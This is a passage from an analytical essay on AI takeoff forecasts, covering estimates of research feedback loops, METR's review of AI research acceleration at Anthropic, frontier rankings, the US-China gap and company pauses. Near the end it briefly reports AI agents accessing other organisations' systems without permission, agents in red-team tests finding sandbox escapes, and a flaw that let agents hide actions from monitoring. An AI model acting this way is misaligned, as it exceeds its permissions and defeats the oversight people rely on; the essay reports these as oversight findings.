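Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r* in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), with a middle value of about 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months in the simple model, ten doublings take about 15 months at the top of that range, 38 months in the middle and roughly 9,000 years at the bottom. Davidson and Houlden's own model is more realistic and lets *r* fall as software approaches its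 limits. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. The pace of *AI 2027* is within the range of these estimates but is not the result they would lead us to expect.

### While people still do part of the work

Full automation is a strong assumption. As long as people do part of the research, a doubling of software efficiency raises total research effort by less than a factor of two. To keep progress from slowing, effort has to rise by 41 per cent with each doubling if *r* = 2, and by 78 per cent if *r* = 1.2. If each doubling raises effort by only 23 per cent, the next one takes longer even at *r* = 2. AI can therefore make research much faster without setting off a runaway acceleration, though one can still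 begin later, when AI takes over more of the work.

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors examine this threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They break the feedback from AI to AI research into separate effects and ask whether these are together strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They find that it is not yet self-sustaining. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for feedback that needs no humans.

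That finding is tentative. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call their choice of parameters very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain link, and the one that matters most here, is how much an increase in AI's abilities speeds up algorithmic progress. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or of computing power for experiments, and the possibility that AI becomes good at research and little else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

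### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

The AI Futures Project's model includes details that the simple version leaves out. It centres on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by software efficiency. Forecasters set the level of effective compute at which an automated coder arrives. The model then projects the growth of chips and staff and calculates how much coding work AI can do over time. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the firm can run. Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, determines how much the firm learns from each. The results raise software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a range of dates.

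The hardest step is choosing the level for an automated coder. The first version relied on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes two "huge weaknesses" of that method. First, nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Second, people disagree strongly about whether the trend should speed up, and the answer changes the dates enormously. The August version therefore lets each forecaster combine time horizons with the newer methods based on revenue and coding uplift.

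The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast. The forecasters now simulate the training of each new model, because a better algorithm helps with research only once the firm has trained a model with it. This delay matters most when progress is fastest. If efficiency could double every eight days but training takes two months, training time limits how fast research can speed up.

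The best-known critic of the model's predecessor, which was published with *AI 2027*, is titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who works in computational physics. In June 2025, titotal objected mainly to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10 per cent less time than the last. Under that assumption, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, wherever it starts. With a first doubling of four months, for example, AI that can do one-hour tasks reaches one-month tasks in about 22 months, and AI that can do only one-second tasks reaches them in about 35 months. A 3,600-fold difference in starting ability changes the date by little more than a year, so the date depends nearly entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly, that the theoretical case for it was thin, and that other curves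 fitted the few data points about as well but gave very different dates.

Lifland, replying for the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended an accelerating trend. He argued that an AI that could do anything a person can would have no upper limit on the length of its tasks, so the horizon must reach infinity at some point, which it cannot do by doubling at a constant rate. He also found it plausible that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. He thought a rough model with visible assumptions was still better than intuition alone.

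The reply shows that the trend may eventually speed up, but not that it had begun to do so in 2025 or that 10 per cent was the right figure. titotal was right that the result depended heavily on that choice. The forecasters came close to conceding this when they later complained about time horizons, and they responded sensibly by adding other methods.

### Could a shortage of computing power break the loop?

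A laboratory can copy its automated researchers, but every experiment they propose needs chips. If a hundred times as many researchers share the same chips, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally to research, and a laboratory multiplies its labour by 100 without adding chips. If labour can replace computing power fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2), research becomes about 30 times as fast. If it replaces computing power poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), research becomes only twice as fast, and no amount of extra labour can make it faster than that.

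In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether research labour can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two were substitutes. When they accounted for experiments near the frontier becoming more expensive as models grow, the two became complements, meaning that a shortage of one holds back the other. The same data therefore supported both sides of the argument over whether a shortage of computing power would slow automated research. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test their ideas at nearly full scale.

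Proponents of a fast takeoff reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. They add that better research taste would help laboratories waste fewer experiments. Both points have merit, but small experiments sometimes give misleading results, and research taste is what AI systems seem to lack most.

The OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team to keep the newest AI also asked about computing power. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the results, the median of the 101 respondents would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power for three months. In a simple model where output doubles if staff and computing power both double, those answers give computing power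 a weight of about 59 per cent and imply that the agents raise output by about 23 per cent. The question was hypothetical and the model is crude, but the answers suggest that chips remain scarce even for a firm with a great many of them.

### The case for slow change

The best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and people and organisations learning to use those products well. The pace of the last stage depends on training, regulation and habit. One of their examples is a sepsis-detection program from the health software company Epic, which missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They also cite survey evidence that 40 per cent of American adults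 had used generative AI by 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Use has grown since then, but people can take years to go from trying a tool to relying on it.

These delays are a weaker objection to a takeoff inside an AI company, because the company can give a model access to all its code and tolerate mistakes that a hospital could not.

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's other points apply inside the laboratory. They observe that the number of AI papers has grown exponentially without a clear matching rise in progress, partly because researchers crowd around the same popular ideas. A million AI researchers trained in the same way could do this even more. They also think that AI systems will have to learn much of what they need from real use, which takes time and can't be replaced by experiments in a data centre. That would slow the step from superhuman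 AI research to other work.

Narayanan and Kapoor later looked for common ground with the *AI 2027* team, and both sides accepted that strong AGI, if developed and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the loop of AI automating AI research can reach strong AGI. Some evidence on this has come from inside AI companies since 2025.

### What AI does for individual researchers

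People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. For a second study, METR brought back ten of those developers and recruited 47 new ones at $50 an hour (METR 2026). The developers listed their tasks in advance, METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one, and they recorded how long each took. This time AI made the work 4 to 20 per cent faster, which METR considers an underestimate because of who was willing to take part.

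Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In an internal survey in April 2026, the average reported gain was a factor of four. In informal polls in October, the figure was 12, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for the Mythos 5 model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

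If coding takes up 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.6 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent takes as long as before. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a real fourfold gain would mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. The author considers that very unlikely, and says that believing it would radically shorten their forecasts.

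Counts of output have a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware reports another of the company's measures, a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The company published these unaudited figures days after filing to go public.

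The size of such a gain depends on how much room for improvement people have left. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly, but the number of apples it picks is weak evidence of how soon it will reach the high branches.

METR tested AI agents on a problem where people had already found nearly all the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR estimates that each further 1 per cent takes a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that fail, according to The Decoder. Six AI models started from the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing power and operating costs, and made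 only small contributions. Frontier laboratories are probably somewhere between the two cases. People have worked on their main training code for years, but the laboratories keep opening new areas where nobody has yet made the easy improvements.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 index measures AI's contribution differently, by estimating how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The last quarter of the work may be much harder than the first, so the share may not keep rising at this rate, although some forecasters have extended the trend. Even if the 26 per cent took no time and nothing else changed, research as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast.

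METR therefore looked mainly at results. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This was higher than an earlier estimate of 1.7, from the documentation of the Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer internal models, three of which finished training between July and October.

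The roughly doubled pace reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is relative to March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff told METR that AI still contributed mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon do more by itself.

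The result depends on how the scores are analysed. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than other companies' models. The index also favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has improved most easily.

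METR also gave reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen again just before the investigation ended, and the index had sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice. METR's researchers had not expected a large acceleration, because diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power should make one hard to achieve. This gives their conclusion a little more weight than if they had gone looking for it.

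METR's full report was about 100 pages long. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Mother Jones reports that one author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

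Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. He defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable in a race, but a company that only wanted to protect a commercial advantage would say the same thing.

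Critics on both sides wanted more evidence. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion said the report "is missing too much". Zvi Mowshowitz found its conclusions unsurprising, but suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should demand the full text. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these measurements closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

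Anthropic's public statements may have been too cautious. In August 2026, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but could give readers the impression that the speedup was smaller.

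### OpenAI's more modest figures

Two weeks later, OpenAI published measurements of its own. By October 2026, its agents were completing 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The company warned that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents.

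OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports uneven results across research tasks. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, 35 per cent of those to launch one, and 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. A laboratory that fully automates monitoring will still have to wait for people to write this code.

The agents' share of the ideas was smaller still. The researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports a slight change with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Some researchers working on the first stage of its training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only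 after the agent suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long. These are the first signs of AI contributing to research taste, and they rest on a few people's recollections.

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at the company's public prices, and kept them running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days every day, 11 times as much as in May. Yet on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024. OpenAI had warned in September, in an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures such as code written and experiments run.

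Anthropic may really have accelerated more than OpenAI, perhaps because it started from a slower pace. The two comparisons also use different versions of the index and different baselines. Outsiders can't settle this without the underlying scores, so the safest reading is that AI has begun to speed up frontier research, by anywhere from a little to a factor of two.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, rates a model's capability for self-improvement as "High" if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to such an engineer equipped with a 2024 model, which suggests that the company is at or past that level. The next level, "Critical", requires either an AI that surpasses human research scientists or a full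 generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Neither company's figures are close to a fivefold acceleration. A company can therefore be well past "High" without having a self-sustaining loop.

### What the measurements say about r

A speed-up from AI, such as METR's factor of two, is some evidence of how much AI adds to research effort, but very little evidence about *r*, which depends on how fast ideas become harder to find. In the simple model, doubling research effort doubles growth at once, whatever *r* is. The value of *r* shows only later, in how quickly the gain fades if effort stays at the new level. After one more doubling of efficiency, growth falls to 71 per cent of its new rate if *r* is 2, to 50 per cent if *r* is 1, and to 37 per cent if *r* is 0.7.

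METR's most direct evidence on *r* is its report that it saw no strong diminishing returns, and no major bottleneck for the next 12 months in algorithms, data or computing power. This is only weak evidence against the lowest published values of *r*, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, METR says it isn't confident in its current view, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. In OpenAI's figures, an 11-fold increase in agents' working time accompanied only a small rise in the pace of progress, which seems to suggest a low *r*. But an hour of an agent's work may contribute far less than an hour of a researcher's. If so, effort rose much less than 11-fold, and the figures are compatible with a high *r*.

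To estimate *r* properly, a laboratory would have to record how much human work, AI work and experimentation went into each gain in efficiency, over several doublings in a row. Whitfill and Cunningham list the data they would like companies to release. Sarma and colleagues call AI's effect on AI research the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains in capability, but expect firms to hesitate to share such figures if their rivals don't. Until firms release these data, the best substitute is to track how a firm's pace of progress and its inputs change over time. If the pace stays at twice the old rate for another year while the firm's use of AI and computing power for experiments grows only slowly, *r* is probably well above 1. If the firm needs ever more agents and chips just to hold that pace, the feedback loop is weaker than *AI 2027* requires, at least until AI can choose the research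 as well as carry it out.

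## Is the frontier held by as few firms and states as assumed?

*AI 2027* describes a frontier held by a few firms, all in the United States or China, with one American company well ahead of its American rivals, which trail by months. In 2026, the scenario was broadly right about the two countries. The number of firms at the frontier depended on where one drew the line. No firm had yet opened a long lead, at least among models that the public could use.

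### How many firms are close to the top

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough count of the firms near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so a gap of 7 points equals about six months. The table applies that rate to each firm's best score as of 2 August 2026.

| Firm | Country | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
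| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 7.0 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.0 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.4 |

The frontier had two firms with a cutoff of one month behind the leader, four with a cutoff of six months, and eight with a cutoff of eight months.

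The order at the frontier changes quickly. Google was fifth in August, but by late October its Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 8 points above Google's October score, or about seven months of progress at the usual rate. One release can move the gap by that much, but this isn't Google's current lag, because Google has released newer models too.

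Other rankings put different companies first. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Google had the top three models in late November. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists only models from Google, Meta and Anthropic in the top ten, with none from OpenAI. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had already overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index that month. None of these rankings directly measures how good a model is at AI research, the ability that matters most for a takeoff.

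### How long a leader stays ahead

The AI Futures Project has cut its estimate of the American leader's advantage to two months at most. Data on individual models also suggest a close race. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after it, up to June 2026, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

But the new leading model often comes from the firm that was already in first place. By the dates in Epoch AI's later table, only nine of the 17 changes moved first place to a different firm. OpenAI held it for about 80 per cent of the period from February 2024 to June 2026, including three continuous stretches of six to seven months. So a firm can lead for half a year even if its lead is always small.

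A difference of a point or less on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can't settle which model is first. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress, but an earlier edition of the index had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error. It also revises old scores as it adds tests, and it has changed the statistics behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

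The bigger gap in the evidence concerns unreleased models. One reader of the AI Futures Project's grading guessed that companies now release their best coding agents only about a month after their own staff get them. If so, public rankings are a fair guide to who is ahead. In *AI 2027*, though, OpenBrain stops releasing its best models once they are useful for research. If a real firm did the same, public rankings would understate its lead just when that lead began to matter most.

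### Two states, but not two equals

*AI 2027* put American companies' share of computing power at about 70 per cent and China's at 10 to 12 per cent, and this split has held up well. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. These figures are based on where the chips are located, which is only a rough guide to who uses them because firms can rent chips in other countries.

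The remaining 18 per cent is nearly twice China's share, but many countries split it, and none has a firm near the top. In Epoch AI's August table, the best model from France's Mistral was about 17 months behind. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), counts 50 models from the United States and 30 from China, and puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

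Chip supply fits the two-state picture less well. In 2025, CFG described how advanced chipmaking depended on Taiwan, mainly on the manufacturer TSMC, and how American export controls had cut China off from Taiwan's AI chips. The controls could make attacking Taiwan more tempting for China, which would have fewer chips to lose and could cut off the United States' supply. TSMC's plan to make 30 per cent of its most advanced chips in Arizona would reduce American dependence on Taiwan, but not end it.

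#### How far behind is China?

According to Epoch AI, every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap on a given day is the time since the best American score was last no higher than that day's best Chinese score, counting scores within a point of each other as equal.

The same method, applied to the newer data, shows that the gap can change abruptly. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was about seven months behind the US frontier. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the gap fell to just over four months. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that firms release models in steps, so the lag depends on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K3 scored between two leading American models,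 and counting from the release of the weaker one gives a lag of more than five months instead of just over four. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's progress and compare the lines.

DeepCent's six-month lag in mid-2026 is well within this range, so *AI 2027* was roughly right about China but wrong about OpenBrain's American rivals. That error matters to the plot because OpenBrain's committee keeps going on the grounds that China is right behind, while a real leader's closest competitors are probably in its own country, under the same government.

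By contrast, Stanford's index reports that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. That figure appears to come from Arena, where Anthropic then led with 1,503 points (Stanford HAI, 2026). A percentage gap in Arena scores means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes.

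The difference in points is more informative. A lead of 40 points, about 2.7 per cent of Anthropic's score, means voters prefer the leading model about 56 per cent of the time. In November, the best Chinese model was 39 points behind the leading model, from Google, so by this measure the gap had barely changed since March. Both accounts can be right, because many everyday questions are too easy to reveal a difference between two good models, while harder tests still show a gap of several months.

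#### Has China centralised its AI work?

In the AI Futures Project's story, Chinese AI projects begin to merge in mid-2026, but the organization had seen no sign of this by August. In November, ITHome was still ranking separate models from Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. These companies compete for the same customers, so they have clearly not merged in the way the story describes. The prediction is late but not refuted, because the fictional merger takes about a year and a government could direct chips to one secret project while companies kept selling their own products.

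If Chinese AI work stays divided, China's 10 per cent of computing power is less of a threat to the leader, since no single Chinese firm has all of it. The division would also make an agreement harder to negotiate and verify, because Beijing would have to restrain half a dozen companies instead of one.

### Open models did not fade

The best open-weight models have so far stayed close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 they have been four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had predicted that open-weight models would fall far behind as leading firms kept their algorithms secret.

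Converting points to months is again uncertain. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal nearly seven months. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The measured lag is shorter, partly because the top score rose unusually fast in early 2026. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. None of these figures suggests that open models are losing ground.

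A lag of that size still allows serious harm. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security patches for the Firefox browser to identify the flaws they fixed. It then built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each, before the patches had reached users.

Aschenbrenner's prediction still holds in a narrower form, because the very best models are closed. But for secrecy to give the United States a durable advantage, as he argued, rivals must also be unable to reach the same level soon afterwards. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models up to the end of 2025 were open-weight, so the evidence on open models is not independent of the evidence on China. A few Chinese companies could therefore end the challenge from open models by no longer releasing their weights. Alibaba already offers Qwen3.7-Max only as an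 online service.

A takeoff might leave fewer developers at the frontier, which secrecy has not done. CFG expects open-weight developers to fall behind in any fast-moving scenario, because closed laboratories would use their own models to extend their lead and governments would want to prevent misuse.

Even if the lag stayed at four months, it would represent a larger gap in capability during a fast takeoff. In September 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when OpenBrain has a research multiplier of 50, an open model four months behind would match the system OpenBrain had in May, when the multiplier was between 4 and 10. The open model could not challenge OpenBrain's dominance, but anyone could download a superhuman programmer, and defenders would have had only four months to prepare. If the takeoff lasted ten years instead of nine months, a four-month lag would hardly affect who was dominant.

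### When a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose a leading firm's AI reaches a certain level two months before a follower's, and each firm's research speeds up by the same factor once its AI reaches that level. The table shows the leader's advantage a year after its AI reached that level, measured in months of research at the ordinary human pace.

| | Multiplier of 1 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|
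| Follower works as fast as the leader from that level on | 2 months | 20 months |
| Follower works half as fast as the leader from that level on | 7 months | 70 months |

If both work at the same speed with a multiplier of 10, the leader has done 12 × 10 = 120 months of research and the follower 10 × 10 = 100. The follower is still two months behind on the calendar, but that lag now equals 20 months of ordinary research. If the follower works half as fast, it has done 50 months of research. The leader reached that point seven months earlier, so the calendar lag has grown from two months to seven.

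A high multiplier thus makes each month of lead more valuable, but it doesn't lengthen the lead by itself. The lead grows only if the follower is slower at the same stage, most likely because it has fewer chips or can no longer copy the leader. Today, followers can learn from published ideas and from the leader's products. A leader that kept its models private would cut off much of that help. Computing power would also matter more, because it would determine how many AI researchers a firm could run. China's current lag of a few months, with a seventh of America's chips, may therefore understate how far behind it would fall in a takeoff.

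The numbers in the right-hand column are still a long way off. Under the assumptions of *AI 2027*, a research multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only 5.5 times, so a two-month lead is worth 11 months of progress at the normal pace. If overall progress merely doubles, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic this autumn, the same lead is worth four months, and a rival could make that up with one good release.

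While multipliers stay low, close competition makes it less likely that one firm will dominate, but it strengthens the incentive to race, since a leader that pauses for a few weeks loses its place. With a fast feedback loop, one firm could still dominate. First place has passed between firms about every three months, so luck would help decide the winner, which might be whichever firm happened to be ahead when research began to accelerate. This gives each firm a reason to hurry even when it is behind.

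The Government Office for Science expects the frontier market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, with much of the gain going to the leading firms and their owners, while capabilities behind the frontier become cheap and widely available. The data from 2026 fit this forecast, but in "Open Frontier", one of the office's own scenarios, many companies and countries compete at the frontier by 2030. A concentrated market doesn't need a dominant firm, since three equal firms could share all of it. The office expects any firm that gains an edge to lose it quickly, but suggests that departments also test their plans against a future in which rivals fail to catch up.

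For a government that wants to slow the race, the location of the firms may matter more than their number. Five of the eight firms in the August table are American, including the two leaders, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. The US government could therefore restrain the closest competitors without a treaty. If American firms stopped, Chinese firms would need roughly four to seven months to catch up at their recent pace, or longer if they depend on copying the American firms.

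## Have firms and governments behaved as the scenarios assume?

The American government could restrain most of the leading AI firms without any other country's agreement, but in 2026 it mainly asked them to limit themselves voluntarily. That fits the scenarios, in which officials usually let the leading company carry on. The companies' behaviour fits less well, because two of them stopped some of their work while rivals were close behind.

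### Companies that stopped for a while

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous capabilities. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This closely matches the scenarios' assumption that a company that might like to stop won't promise to, because others may carry on.

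The change also shows how weak voluntary pledges are. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and 13 other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. Each company would set its own, and nobody could enforce the promise.

In mid-2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were testing them. Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer and stopped training its most capable models in September. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the September pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI used the pause to block internet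 access and to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

These pauses could have hurt the companies that made them. In August, about three weeks of ordinary progress separated the two leading firms on the Epoch index, so a pause of that length could drop the leader to second place. No team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, but OpenAI has now done so. OpenAI had less to lose than players in the last turn of a game, who lose everything by waiting. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it had a successor to the shelved model by November.

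When OpenAI paused, it also knew what had gone wrong, could fix it in weeks and could test the fix. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee has to decide what to do about a model that may be working against the company, when nobody knows how to fix it or how long that would take. A company that pauses for a known problem it can fix quickly hasn't shown that it would pause for an open-ended one, especially if a rival seemed likely to use the time to overtake it.

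Some of the pressure for restraint came from inside the industry. Employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators who would work inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

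A company can let evaluators in without anyone else's agreement and lose little, but a company that limits its pace alone falls behind, and competitors that do so together may also have to satisfy antitrust law. So far, the companies have taken up the part of the proposal that doesn't depend on trusting a rival. Evaluators could still make a later agreement on pace easier, because someone would have to confirm that each company was keeping to it.

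### What outside evaluators may see

Mother Jones reports that Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Anthropic compares such evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a regulator and have a legal right to see a bank's records, while METR's access still depends on company policy. METR also acknowledged in May that some of its staff "have strong social ties" to people who work at AI companies.

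METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic showed how much outsiders can learn from such access, and how much of what they learn a company can keep from the public. A smaller review at OpenAI, by METR and Redwood Research, is more relevant to safety. On 22 October, the two groups reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the groups that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

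This oversight is better than that in *AI 2027*, because independent specialists found a weakness in the monitoring of OpenAI's agents and the public learned of it. But the specialists had no power to stop OpenAI from using those agents while the weakness existed, and they still have to rely on OpenAI's word that it has fixed the weakness. The companies also decided when to pause and when to resume, whereas a government board of the kind Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have had a say in both decisions.

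### Promises made at the White House

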